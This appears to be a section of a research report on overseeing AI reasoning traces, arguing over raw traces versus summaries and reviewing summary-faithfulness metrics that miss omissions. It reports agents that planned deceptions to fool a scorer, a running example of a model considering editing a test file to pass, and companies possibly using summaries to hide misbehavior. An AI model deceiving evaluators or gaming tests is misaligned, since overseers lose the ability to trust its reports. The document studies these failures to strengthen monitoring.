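Raw access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Sato, a METR staff member, said METR had redacted some longer reasoning extracts from its GPT-5 report and that this did not affect its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In both cases METR could tell readers that material was missing, whereas a summary ordinarily doesn't indicate that anything was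 left out. None of these episodes involved a company using a summarizer to hide misbehavior. A company could plausibly do so, and people who see only summaries would struggle to detect it, but this risk remains untested.

### Cost, misreading and faithfulness

Defenders of summaries can point to the cost of the Hugging Face investigation. In six days, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI supplied free, and their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. They said the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. An independent researcher with the same transcripts but an ordinary budget could not have repeated it.

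But the cost of reading raw transcripts does not justify withholding them. Wijk and colleagues used models to find important passages, then read selected parts of the transcripts themselves, much as Anthropic's reviewers do when they look for misuse by customers. Because of the cost, raw access will help well-funded evaluators more than independent researchers, unless the company also pays for the computing.

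Raw reasoning can also mislead. The agents planned elaborate deceptions because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting flags they had worked out by other means. A reviewer who believed the reasoning would have described a safeguard that apparently didn't exist. A reviewer with only the traces would have been more likely to make this mistake than Wijk and colleagues, who also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. A summary would probably have repeated the agents' false belief, with less detail to check it against.

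A third objection is that the raw trace may itself be unfaithful. METR replies that this depends on how much reasoning a behavior requires. In an experiment from its 2025 progress report, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This supports reading traces to detect complex plans, but it is less help with simple misbehavior that a model can carry out without writing anything down. The objection applies at least as much to summaries.

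In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published an issue brief also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief supports monitoring but declines to recommend that companies disclose traces to the public, so that developers don't face outside pressure to "sanitize" them. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but it is weaker against private access like METR's to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was covered by a nondisclosure agreement. The brief makes no recommendation about that kind of access.

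## What summary faithfulness metrics measure and what they miss

Researchers have been building automatic metrics for summaries for more than twenty years, and a current one can check thousands of summaries against their sources without a human reader. Most of these metrics either compare a summary with one that a person wrote or check for hallucinations, so a summary that omits the one sentence a safety reviewer needs can still get a perfect score. A company that offers reviewers only summaries could try to reassure them with such a score.

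Faithfulness metrics usually miss omissions because they measure precision, the share of the summary's content that the source supports. A summary with no hallucinations has perfect precision however much it leaves out. Coverage is a form of recall, the share of the source's content that the summary keeps.

### Word overlap

Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004, and it became the most popular metric in the field. It compares a summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote, by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two share.

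ROUGE-N recall = n-grams in the reference that also appear in the summary ÷ all n-grams in the reference

Suppose the reference is "the model fixed the program" and the summary is "the model broke the program". Four of the reference's five words appear in the summary, so the score for single words is 0.8, even though the summary is false. The score for two-word sequences is 0.5.

ROUGE also doesn't compare a summary with its source. If the reference summary leaves out that the model thought about editing a test file, mentioning it doesn't raise a summary's score. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared ROUGE with human ratings of whether news summaries were consistent with their articles. The correlation for single-word matches was 0.11 with one reference summary and 0.18 with eleven, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

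Researchers still use ROUGE to measure general quality. *PrefixNLI* (2025), for example, uses a version of ROUGE for content quality and a different metric for faithfulness.

### Checking whether the source supports the summary

Later metrics compare the summary with the source itself. Many use natural language inference (NLI), in which a model estimates whether one passage implies another. Early attempts worked poorly because researchers applied NLI models trained on pairs of sentences to whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, split the source and the summary into sentences and scored every pair. In the simplest version of their method, each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that best supports it, and the summary gets the average of these scores.

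Their best version learns how to combine the pair scores. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, about 5 points better than earlier work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model for this kind of check, trained to recognize realistic factual errors written by GPT-4. The model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. A company could afford to run a checker like this on every summary it produces.

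A second group of metrics relies on questions. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, in which one model writes questions about the summary and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score measures how closely the answers match. If the summary gives 12% for a figure and the trace gives 21%, the answers differ and the score falls. But all the questions come from the summary, so none of them can be about something it left out.

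A third approach breaks the text into atomic statements. *FActScore* (2023) checks each statement against a source of knowledge and reports a simple fraction.

FActScore = statements that the source supports ÷ all statements in the text

According to the paper, the metric measures precision but not recall, so a model may score higher by writing fewer facts. If a summary makes ten statements and the source supports nine, the summary scores 0.9. Deleting the unsupported statement raises the score to 1.

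This could matter if a company tuned its summarizer to score well. A summarizer could easily misstate ambiguous passages like those METR's investigators struggled to paraphrase after the Hugging Face attack. A wrong paraphrase would lower its score, but leaving the passage out would not. Tuning for precision could therefore plausibly train a summarizer to drop ambiguous remarks, including some that a reviewer would most want to see.

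The method also rests on assumptions that suit biographies better than reasoning. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three: whether the source supports a statement is beyond dispute, every statement is equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. A raw trace routinely contradicts itself, because the model proposes an answer, finds a mistake and proposes another. One paragraph of the trace might support the sentence "the model decided to edit the test file" before a later one contradicts it.

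The summary line from the program-repair example, "Examined the failing tests and compared several possible fixes," should get a perfect score from all these metrics, even though it omits the idea of editing the test file. The trace implies the line, any question about the line gets the same answer from the trace and the summary, and the trace supports each of the line's atomic statements.

### The metrics in use now

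Researchers still use several of the older tools. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports faithfulness on eight datasets with SummaC and AlignScore, a model trained on several kinds of text comparison. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few resources, uses question-based metrics. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the original MiniCheck model, is a common choice for checking claims against a document. *PrefixNLI* uses it to decide whether the source supports each summary sentence, then calculates the share that pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also uses it as its verifier.

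Many evaluators now use a general model as a judge instead of a specialized one. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared both kinds of checker with human labels on four datasets. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy on whole summaries. HHEM is the model behind a public hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara, and FaithBench is a dataset of difficult cases.

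| Checker | Average over four datasets | FaithBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini as judge | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 77.4% | 62.5% |

The FaithBench results are somewhat unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o, because the dataset's articles were chosen using disagreements among several checkers, including those two. Tamber and colleagues did much better with FaithJudge, which shows a judge model other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people, before asking it about a new summary. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. This works for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but a trace that a model has just written has no annotated summaries.

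The judges in the table are old, but recent scores on LLM-AggreFact, the leading public benchmark, still leave room for improvement. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports results from its leaderboard, which grew out of the MiniCheck work. In November 2026, the best score on the benchmark's set of CNN news summaries was 76.45, and the next best was 70.1. The six systems with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9 and 67.8 on this set.

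Agreement with human labels is also an imperfect test of whether a metric is strict enough. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people's labels are often closer to an average over the summary's sentences. A metric that gives a high score despite one bad sentence among several good ones may therefore agree with people better than a stricter metric. This leniency is a problem for a safety reviewer, because one invented sentence about a model's motive could change how the reviewer interprets the whole summary.

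Even a checker with perfect accuracy on these benchmarks would not count omissions. Vectara's leaderboard guards against models that write almost nothing by tracking how often they reply in five words or fewer, but a fluent paragraph that drops the only suspicious sentence passes that check. The articles behind the leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues describe were also short, with a median length of about 217 words, so a checker's accuracy on news is weak evidence of its accuracy on a long trace.

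### Scoring completeness separately

Some metrics do count what a summary leaves out. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) has a language model grade summaries in two steps, which produce three scores. The model first labels each summary sentence with a type of factual error or with "no error". It then goes through a list of key facts and records which summary sentences, if any, express each one.

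Faithfulness = summary sentences without an error ÷ all summary sentences

Completeness = key facts that the summary includes ÷ all key facts

Conciseness = summary sentences that express a key fact ÷ all summary sentences

In an example from the paper, a summary has three sentences and the list has four key facts. The summary scores 33% for faithfulness because only one sentence is free of errors, 75% for completeness because it includes three of the key facts, and about 66% for conciseness because two of its sentences express key facts.

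Grading completeness this way brings scores much closer to human judgment than asking for a general rating. On faithfulness, several methods matched human labels for news summaries about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for SummaC and FineSurE and 0.84 for G-Eval, an earlier method in which a model rates the summary as a whole. On completeness, FineSurE reached 0.69 when people wrote the key facts and 0.57 when a model did. G-Eval's relevance rating, its closest equivalent to completeness, reached 0.31, lower than the 0.48 ROUGE reached by matching single words.

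The weak point is the list of key facts, which people write or a model can derive from a reference summary. A list made from a summary can't include anything that summary omitted. If the test-file idea isn't on the list, leaving it out doesn't affect completeness, and including it lowers conciseness. A five-sentence summary in which four sentences express key facts and the fifth reports the test-file idea would score 80% on conciseness, and deleting the fifth sentence would raise the score to 100%.

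*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry et al., 2025) scores a model's answer by the share of the source's relevant atomic statements that the answer includes, so it doesn't need a fixed list.

Comprehensiveness = relevant statements included ÷ (relevant statements included + relevant statements missing)

They tested three ways of computing the metric. The NLI version extracts statements from both texts, discards those that aren't relevant to the user's request, and checks which of the remaining statements the answer implies. The question-based version writes questions about both texts and compares the answers. In the third and simplest version, a model reads everything at once and lists what the answer includes and omits. It worked surprisingly well compared with the other two, though it was less robust and its results were harder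 to interpret.

Without the relevance filter, this metric measures coverage. With the filter, it could miss the same sentences as FineSurE. If the user asked Claude to repair a program, a passing thought about editing the tests might well get a low relevance score, and the filter would delete it before the metric counts anything. This problem looks fixable, because an evaluator could replace the user's request with the reviewer's, for example "find any sign that the model considered cheating".

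The amount of computation is harder to fix. The NLI version compares every statement in the summary with every statement in the trace, in both directions, and also compares the trace's statements with one another. That takes 2,360 comparisons for a summary of 10 statements and a trace of 40, and almost 300,000 for a summary of 50 and a trace of 500.

### Why judges overlook omissions

The simplest option is to give a judge the source and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that AI systems draft from medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single error, either a fact removed or a statement added or altered. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half,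 so guessing would score 0.5.

Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Telling the judges to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the omission scores by less than 0.1. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none could reliably tell notes with omissions from perfect ones at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

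Fox and colleagues think a judge asked the open question has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. So they tried listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single long prompt that used the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. This is an improvement, but even the long prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

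The main test used judges from one model family without extended reasoning, so a stronger setup might do better. A judge from a second family had the same difficulty with omissions, though one design flagged about 20% of the flawed notes with few false alarms. The problem also exists outside medicine. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models saw an original text and an edited copy side by side. The models were good at finding inserted passages, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deleted ones.

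A trace is harder to evaluate than a consultation in at least one respect. The fact lists for the medical notes had roughly 25 to 33 core facts each, far fewer than the statements in a long trace. Listing all of a trace's statements is itself a kind of summarization, and the model that makes the list may omit a half-sentence the safety reviewer needs.

A reader without the source is even worse off. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) deleted steps from the middle of correct mathematical solutions and asked three models, which hadn't seen the originals, to rate the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. The average rating was still around 3 when 70% of the middle steps were missing. The experiment tested shortened solutions rather than summaries, but an outside researcher with only a commercial summary is in a similar position. Asking another model whether the summary looks complete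 would probably falsely reassure them.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead alters the source trace. To find out whether a summary reports that a model thought about editing the test file, an evaluator could change "test file" to "log file" in the trace and leave the summary unchanged. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are given each version of the trace.

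Change = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original − the same average given the altered version

The edit should make the summary's wording much less probable if the summary mentions the test file, and should make little difference if it doesn't. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. With several alterations per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 on four small open models, compared with 0.640 for the best method that used only the text.

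Part of that result came from wording, because harmless rephrasing of the source also changed the probabilities. When the researchers subtracted this effect from the score for a single alteration, AUROC fell to about 0.6. The greater limitation for oversight is that someone has to choose which fact to test, a step Karkehabadi and colleagues leave outside the method's scope. A reviewer can use the method to check whether a summary reports a suspicious sentence only if they already know which sentence to alter.

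### Who decides what is important

Any summary leaves things out, so a fair measure of completeness needs some idea of importance. The oldest systematic approach is the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. According to *QAPyramid* (2024), a later refinement, experts first break reference summaries into small units of content, and annotators then check which units appear in the summary being tested.

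In the original method, several people summarize the same source, and each unit's weight is the number of their summaries that contain it. The few units that appear in every summary form the top of the pyramid, and the many that appear in only one form the base.

Pyramid score = total weight of the units in the summary ÷ highest total possible with the same number of units

Suppose four people summarize the program-repair trace. All four say what was wrong with the program, three describe the fix, and one mentions the idea of editing the test file, so these points get weights of 4, 3 and 1. A summary with the fault and the fix scores 7/7, or 1. A summary with the fault and the test-file idea scores 5/7, or 0.71. The method gives the least weight to the test-file idea, which is the point a reviewer most needs, and would have given it no weight if none of the four writers had mentioned it.

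The method suits its original purpose of conveying what most readers would want to know, because agreement among several writers is good evidence of importance to those readers. But a safety reviewer has unusual interests, and the content they need is rare almost by definition.

More recent metrics learn what is important from past summaries, with much the same result. QuestEval extends the question-based approach by generating questions about the source as well as the summary. Its recall score depends on how many of the questions about the source a reader could answer from the summary.

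Recall = sum over the source's questions of (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) ÷ sum of the weights

The weight is a model's estimate of how likely a human summary is to answer the question. Scialom and colleagues trained that model on news summaries, and they acknowledge that importance depends on the reader. For example, the buyer and the seller may care about different details of a contract. The full metric's correlation with human ratings of relevance was 0.39 with the learned weights and 0.375 with equal weights. The gain was small even for news, the kind of text the model was trained on.

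QuestEval can also miss small words that reveal a motive. The answers to its questions are names and nouns, so "the user's note suggests 12%" could produce a question about the note. The interpretation of one agent's intent depended on the phrase "less suspicious", which contains no noun and would probably produce no question. QuestEval's recall score also counts a question as answered even if the summary's answer is wrong, so that kind of error can only show up in the precision score.

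In medicine, learning from past summaries makes more sense. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians would include in their own summaries. The training summaries were written before language models came into wide use. The system flags sentences with high predicted importance that an AI summary leaves out. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a language model judge did, and checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents.

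The clinicians were the right people to learn from because they also use the summaries. A company could similarly train a model on the passages its safety reviewers have quoted in past incident reports. Its measure of importance would be much closer to a reviewer's than any learned from news. But the model might miss new kinds of misbehavior, and it would have few examples to learn from because suspicious passages are rare.

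### A trace with forty statements

An invented example shows how much the choice of weights matters. A trace contains 40 atomic statements, one of them suspicious. Summary A keeps 10 ordinary statements, while Summary B keeps 9 ordinary statements and the suspicious one. Neither summary contains a hallucination.

Both summaries score 10/10 on support, because the trace backs every statement in them, and 10/40 on coverage, because each keeps 10 of the trace's 40 statements. Neither score gives a reviewer a reason to prefer B.

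Weighted coverage counts some statements more than others.

Weighted coverage = total weight of the statements that the summary keeps ÷ total weight of all statements in the trace

If the suspicious statement has a weight of 50 and each of the other 39 statements has a weight of 1, the total weight of the trace is 89.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Coverage | 10/40 (0.25) | 10/40 (0.25) |
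| Weighted coverage | 10/89 (0.11) | 59/89 (0.66) |

The weights are illustrative, and nothing about the trace makes 50 the right number. With a weight of 5, A would score 0.23 and B 0.32, a difference that could easily disappear in an average over many traces. A reviewer who would accept almost any loss of ordinary detail to keep the suspicious statement needs a very high weight, or could simply record whether the summary kept the statement.

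Choosing the weights is the hard part, and mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose an automatic system correctly gives the suspicious statement a weight of 50 but also gives 50 to four harmless ones, perhaps because they contain the word "password". The total weight is now 285. A summary with those four harmless statements and six ordinary ones scores 206/285, or 0.72, although it omits the only statement that matters. Summary B falls to 59/285, or 0.21.

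People and models also disagree about what is serious unless they have written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66. The two comparisons used different models and items, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a company that wanted to report weighted coverage for traces would do well to publish its rubric first. The rubric could start with the kinds of content a reviewer looks for, such as plans to cheat and deceptions the model considered, and give each a weight.

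Using weighted coverage on live traces is also circular. A system that could reliably give the suspicious statement a high weight would already have found it, and could send it straight to the reviewer. Weighted coverage is more useful for testing a summarizer on traces where the evaluator already knows which statements are suspicious, for example because the evaluator inserted them.

### Measuring selective omission

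Summary A looks worse than B, but a summarizer that picked 10 of the 40 statements at random would also leave out the suspicious one 75% of the time. Its weighted coverage would be 0.11 when it left that statement out and 0.66 when it included it, for an average of 0.25, the same as its ordinary coverage.

Selective omission is a difference between two retention rates, measured over many traces.

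Suspicious retention = suspicious statements kept ÷ all suspicious statements

Ordinary retention = matched ordinary statements kept ÷ all matched ordinary statements

A summarizer omits selectively if it keeps suspicious statements less often than matched ordinary ones, by more than chance would explain. A matched ordinary statement is one of similar length that appears at a similar point in the trace. Suppose 100 traces each contain one suspicious statement and one matched ordinary statement. If the summaries keep 25 of the ordinary statements and 5 of the suspicious ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A handful of traces wouldn't be enough, because a summarizer that kept a quarter of all statements regardless of content would still omit all of eight suspicious statements about one time in ten.

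Coverage measures how much of the reasoning a summary keeps but not which parts, so neither a low nor a high score shows whether the summarizer drops suspicious statements more often than ordinary ones. For example, if a summarizer always kept the 39 ordinary statements and dropped the one suspicious statement, it would have 97.5% coverage and perfect support. Its retention would be 100% for ordinary statements and zero for suspicious ones.

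The matching matters because suspicious statements are often short and often appear in the middle of a trace. Without it, a summarizer that favored long sentences and conclusions would seem to leave out statements because they were suspicious, when it was only selecting by length and position.

Repetition can distort the comparison too. In the clean medical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and judges had the most trouble noticing that a fact had been removed from one place when it still appeared in another. If the main approach appears six times in a trace and the test-file idea appears once, a summary is more likely to include the approach for that reason alone. A careful comparison would therefore also match ideas by how often they are mentioned.

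Choosing a comparison group is harder when the model rejected the idea in question. Many suspicious statements concern such ideas, and a summarizer may drop rejected ideas of every kind. If a summarizer keeps 5% of rejected ideas, whether suspicious or harmless, comparing those two groups would show no selective omission, while comparing the suspicious ideas with ordinary statements would show a large gap. The reviewer misses the same sentences either way, but an evaluator who runs both comparisons learns what to change, since a summarizer that drops rejected ideas of every kind may only need an instruction to report them.

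## What summarizers leave out and what they invent

Researchers have measured omission and hallucination mostly in summaries of ordinary documents, such as medical consultations, research papers and news articles, where anyone who has the document can check the summary against it. The results give a rough idea of how often summarizers fail. They also show which kinds of content summarizers tend to leave out, which is more useful to a safety reviewer.

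### Clinical notes

In medicine, a second doctor can judge whether a missing sentence mattered. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments of 25 notes each, and each experiment used a different set of instructions or steps. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

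The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They found 1,712 omissions among the transcripts' 49,590 sentences, or 3.45%. The share of clinically relevant sentences that the notes left out is higher than 3.45%, because only relevant sentences could count as omissions, while the total includes every sentence in the conversations.

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% versus 16.7%). But omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. Someone relying on these notes would have missed an important fact more than three times as often as they read an important falsehood.

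Limited length explains why the notes left out most of a consultation, but not which parts they left out. The average consultation had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29. In one series of experiments, the model filled in a structured form, and the researchers added rules such as including all important negations ("no fever") and preserving quantities. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 across 25 notes, even though the new rules also told the model to be "ultra-concise".

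Another change, having the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, made the notes worse. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25, compared with an experiment in which the model wrote the note directly. Fox and colleagues had found that listing facts first helped a judge notice omissions, so the step may be useful for checking a summary but harmful for writing one. The result also suggests that summarizing a summary can introduce more errors.

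These experiments used one model, now several generations old, and small sets of consultations. The researchers were also improving instructions for their own product. Still, the experiments show that a summarizer can keep nearly all the important information when its designers know what that is and specify it in the instructions.

Studies of emergency medicine are mildly reassuring about the average summary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 visits and found hallucinations and omissions of relevant information, though individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated completeness on a scale of 1 to 5, and model-written notes averaged 4.00 while physicians' notes averaged 4.16. But the model's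 notes received 12 ratings of 2 (8%), compared with 3 (2%) for the physicians' notes. These counts are small, but a safety reviewer should care more about the few poor notes than about the averages.

Omission was a known problem before the current generation of models. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) labeled what summaries of conversations had left out and found that using this information could greatly improve a poor summary. However, it was difficult to find the omitted content automatically.

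### Lost qualifications

A summary can report the right finding but leave out the details that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source abstracts and articles. One abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and did not mention the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

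Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim: dropping a limit on whom the claim covers, changing a past-tense result to the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had at least one such broad conclusion. The accuracy instruction was not to introduce any inaccuracies.

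| Text | Plain request | With accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models, the accuracy instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might prompt models to produce them, but did not test this. The instructions that worked in the clinical experiments were more specific. They told the model what to keep, as in "preserve quantities", instead of leaving it to decide what accuracy requires.

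Summaries by the three Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the originals, and setting the models to their least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The measure is also strict, because it counts changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening the claim. Many readers would consider that a change of style, so the table probably overstates how often a summary would mislead someone.

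Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also compared 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Peters and Chin-Yee think training may be the cause. People who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and the model then learns to leave out hedges. This is plausible, but their experiment compared finished models, so it could not isolate the effect of training.

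Hedges in a reasoning trace often show what information the model had. Suppose a model writes, "The backup probably worked, but I haven't checked." If the summary reads "Confirmed the backup and moved on", the summarizer has invented a check. If it reads "The backup worked", the summarizer has only dropped a qualification, but a reviewer can no longer tell that the model was about to report something it hadn't verified.

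### Invented content

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarization, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches that of Asgari and colleagues. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

Hallucination rates are hard to compare partly because some researchers count sentences and others count whole summaries. A per-sentence rate that sounds negligible can still be a serious problem for whole documents. For example, if 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 35% of 29-sentence notes contain at least one.

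Vectara's hallucination leaderboard measures the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. Vectara rebuilt it in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and told models to keep each summary under 20% of the original's length. Its own detector found hallucinations in 3.3% of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although all three were much more capable models. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and for more complex ones, such as technical manuals.

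The ranking of models depends on the test. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives results from the leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues built around annotated examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 6.65%, close to the best on the poster, while GPT-4o had 15.85%. Vectara's figures therefore don't show that reasoning models are generally worse summarizers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but greater capability did not guarantee a more faithful summary.

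A larger audit, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), tested the summarizers built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 American news articles, collecting 41,331 summaries. A model checked each summary sentence against its article, and on a sample it agreed with human labels 94% of the time. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

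Most of the errors were small, usually caused by imprecise wording or by background information that the summarizer had added, which tended to be true. Only about 5% of the inaccuracies, or less than 1% of all sentences, were made-up claims. This is a fairly good result for a newspaper reader but less reassuring for a safety reviewer, because imprecise wording can turn "considered editing the test file" into "edited the test file".

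Repetition seems to cause some errors. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% on reports of a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain. The most common mistakes were naming the wrong side or the wrong blood vessel. The researchers attribute them to the many similar terms repeated in the reports, which the models combine incorrectly. A long trace can be repetitive in the same way, for example when a model tries eight versions of a fix to three files with similar names. A summarizer could easily attach a suspicious step to the wrong attempt or merge it with a harmless one.

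Other errors may come from making the story more coherent than the source. A summary reads better if one event leads to the next, but the source doesn't always connect them. In the clinical notes, 20 of the 191 hallucinations involved causes, and some of the instructions explicitly barred the model from linking causes to conditions unless the physician had. Another 56 were negation errors, many of which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. No experiment here tested whether smoothing the story produced these errors, so this explanation has weaker support than the one about repeated terms.

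People agree fairly easily on what counts as a hallucination. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, agreement between two annotators ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, depending on the type of error. Importance is harder to agree on, as Fox and colleagues found with models. This may be one reason benchmarks concentrate on what summaries invent. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines every available dataset in which people have marked hallucinated passages in a model's output, but it does not cover omissions.

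### Content in the middle

Models often use the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, noted that this was already known from question answering and could be worse for summaries, whose important content may be anywhere in the source. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, then found that across six datasets, models summarized the beginning and end faithfully but neglected the middle. When the researchers reordered the documents, summaries became less faithful if the important documents were in the middle, which suggests that position itself was partly responsible.

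*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) compared where models found their evidence with where the content of reference summaries came from. All of the untrained base models neglected the middle of the document. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in every dataset except one, where they favored the end. This is a reason to doubt that the models neglected the middle simply because it contains less worth keeping.

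This bias was difficult to fix. Training on documents with their parts shuffled could reduce it but made the models' evidence and citations worse. Wan and colleagues found that instructions could direct a model's attention to a particular part of the text, which helps only if someone knows which part matters. More elaborate methods gave limited improvements.

Position doesn't always matter, though. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which sorting tweets by dialect led summaries to favor whichever group came first. But in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024), neither models nor people showed a notable preference for early posts when posts from several social groups were in random order.

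Repetition may explain why these results differ. If a view appears throughout a shuffled collection, a summarizer can skip the middle and still find it elsewhere, but it would miss a remark that appears only in the middle. The studies did not test this explanation directly, and current models may use long inputs more evenly than the ones tested. Still, these results give the most reason for concern about a single sentence halfway through a very long trace.

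### Rare and hesitant opinions

Research on public consultations comes closest to testing whether summarizers drop unusual content more often than common content. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models summarized 1,000 Americans' written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed their lives. A smaller model, trained on thousands of human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

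The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their view differed from most people's. Opinions from those who said yes scored lower in every model's summaries, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a participant's account of using AI to help brew kombucha. These scored lower for most models, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers chose opinions at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002.

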